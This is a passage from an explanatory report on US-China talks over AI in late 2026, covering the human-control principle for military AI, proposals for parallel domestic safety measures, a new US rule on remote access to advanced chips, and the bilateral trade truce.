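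It is unclear whether the November round took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a reposted Straits Times report. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next session. On 24 November, a caption in a commentary by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the session as due that month.

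### A person in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a wider version of the Lima principle. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first version might require a person to approve every firing of a ship's missile defences, but the second probably wouldn't.

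According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Its account didn't mention specific limits on military systems, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). China may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but the two governments will have no shared text to consult if they disagree about it.

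The article also raises the question of what would count as enough human involvement. A commander might approve a whole operation once, or might have to confirm each strike. An officer who spends a few seconds approving a computer's list of targets is also involved, at least formally. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

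Self-interest gives less protection here than it does for nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than an opponent. In a naval battle, the side that waits for people to approve each shot could lose to the side that doesn't. That gives both sides a reason to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither could detect the other's cheating in time to respond. Liao thinks that unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

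The understanding could still be useful. Officials on both sides can cite it when their own armed forces ask for more autonomy, and it gives negotiators a reason to define its terms, though neither side has published any definitions so far.

### What each government wants

The US government wants to stay ahead in AI. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In a speech at the summit, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with some bad elements that people had to watch. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it. In September, he had already dismissed calls for new AI rules at home as a "hoax", though some came from the heads of AI companies.

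Bessent also said in the November speech that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". He was talking about relations as a whole, and none of his AI proposals would require an American company to hold back if a Chinese one did.

Other Americans disagree with the administration. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the sabotage proposal MAIM, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, so such proposals may get more attention in the new Congress. But attention is far from enough to pass a law, and a treaty would be harder still because it would need 67 Senate votes.

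Xi speaks more warmly about cooperation. In Shenzhen he said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. But China refuses to slow its own AI development. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and supports talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern the technology.

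A larger role for the UN would suit China, which has many allies there and is behind in the AI race. It would also suit smaller countries that have no say in a two-power deal. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to be heard in the talks, because everyone would suffer if a powerful model went wrong. But a larger UN role is close to the globalist regulation that the Trump administration rejects. The two governments therefore disagree about who should make the rules as well as what the rules should be.

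Their interests overlap more on a shared scale of risk, which Yuyuan Tantian puts first on its list for the talks. The two sides would agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. An American official who received a Chinese warning would then know how bad the problem was. The scale itself would restrict nobody, but a later agreement could attach limits to its higher levels. Negotiators would have to be careful with details, because explaining why a model is dangerous may tell a rival how to build one.

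### Safety in parallel

Even if neither government will let the other restrain it, each could adopt safety measures at home. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China would each require their own developers to test models, secure them and report accidents, and would share what they learned when it was safe. They wouldn't need a treaty, inspectors or trust in each other.

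Abiri's commentary proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, and that would fit this approach. China already has rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. Yuyuan Tantian reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that his state could go first and build trust while the federal government moved more slowly. That might work for testing standards, but a state can't run an incident channel with Beijing and has no power over export controls or military systems.

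Parallel action is stable because it doesn't depend on what the other side does. A government that requires tests because it fears an accident at home has no reason to drop them when its rival cheats. For this to hold, restraint must be worth more than racing even while the rival races, which means the payoff S must be greater than P. An inexpensive test that prevents disasters may easily meet this condition. A pause meets it only if the government thinks a mutual race would be extremely dangerous.

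This also means that parallel action tends to stop at measures that require little sacrifice. According to one reading from Brookings, each side has so far promised only what it already preferred. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly argue that states keep most treaties because the treaties require so little of them. This criticism applies well to the nuclear promise. It applies less well to the incident channel, because a government would have to report embarrassing accidents that it would sometimes want to hide.

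Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each still hopes to do well in the race. But he thinks the dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

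Events since then mostly support McGuire. A summit two months later added one unwritten principle, and the incident channel still had no public rules. Yuyuan Tantian is more hopeful, saying both sides now want to cooperate and only have to work out how. But it is a state media account and has reason to present the talks favorably. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations get worse, depending on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

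A serious accident might also change what the two countries can agree on. The incidents of the summer of 2026 gave both governments something specific to discuss. A worse incident could make leaders more afraid of the technology or lead them to blame each other.

### New chip rules during a trade truce

While officials prepared for Shenzhen, the US government closed a gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government released a rule to restrict this on 16 November, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

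Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, these chips would take about 15 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 42 years to perform 10²⁷, so the rule covers amounts of computing power far too small for the largest training runs. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

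National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting its work between linked data centres. The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too, with an exception for American companies, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to reach people who aren't supposed to have them.

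The rule could matter a great deal if Washington enforces it strictly. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Both the rentals and the smuggling are now under scrutiny, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

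The rule could help or hurt verification. Exporters are expected to keep records of data centres' checks on who owns their customers, so American officials could learn more about what Chinese companies rent. But companies that can't rent abroad may turn to Chinese-made chips at home, which American officials find much harder to count. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own.

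Like the earlier chip controls, the rule applies whether or not China shows restraint on AI. Nobody in the administration has publicly proposed offering licences in return for a commitment.

Washington and Beijing disagree about whether the rule breaks an existing deal. BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents, meaning the trade truce under which each side has suspended some tariffs and export controls. It also warned of unspecified countermeasures.

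The trade truce is the clearest example of reciprocity between the two governments, although it doesn't limit AI. Companies find out at the border whether a tariff has gone up, so neither side can cheat for long. Either government can restore its restrictions within days. They renew the truce for short periods, most recently for two months from 10 November, so neither has to trust the other far into the future. A limit on training runs has none of these advantages unless inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

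China could easily have retaliated against the chip rule by letting its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States return on 27 November. It had suspended the ban as part of the truce, and it produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the other main terms of the truce also expire.

Beijing seems to be delaying its response rather than dropping the matter. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted and could still act later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China had kept the AI dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further. Xi also has a domestic reason to keep relations calm, because a Communist Party congress in 2027 is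 expected to give him a fourth term.

The same officials run the trade truce and the AI talks, so a dispute over one could still end the other. According to BIS, Bessent's own Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the American chip rule. The two countries are also in dispute over the copying of AI models. In September, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, the US government accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China's embassy had called a similar accusation in April baseless.

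Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda. Preparations for the leaders' meeting have focused mainly on trade. Reuters expects the meeting to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each side's goods and the future of the truce. In late November, officials held their first talks on farm trade under a new trade council, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. The United States is also investigating whether China and other countries make more goods than the world can absorb, which could lead to new tariffs.

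The public can comment on the chip rule until 19 January, nine days after the truce expires. Unless the two presidents reach an understanding in Miami, Beijing may have to decide whether to renew the truce before it knows if Washington will soften the rule.
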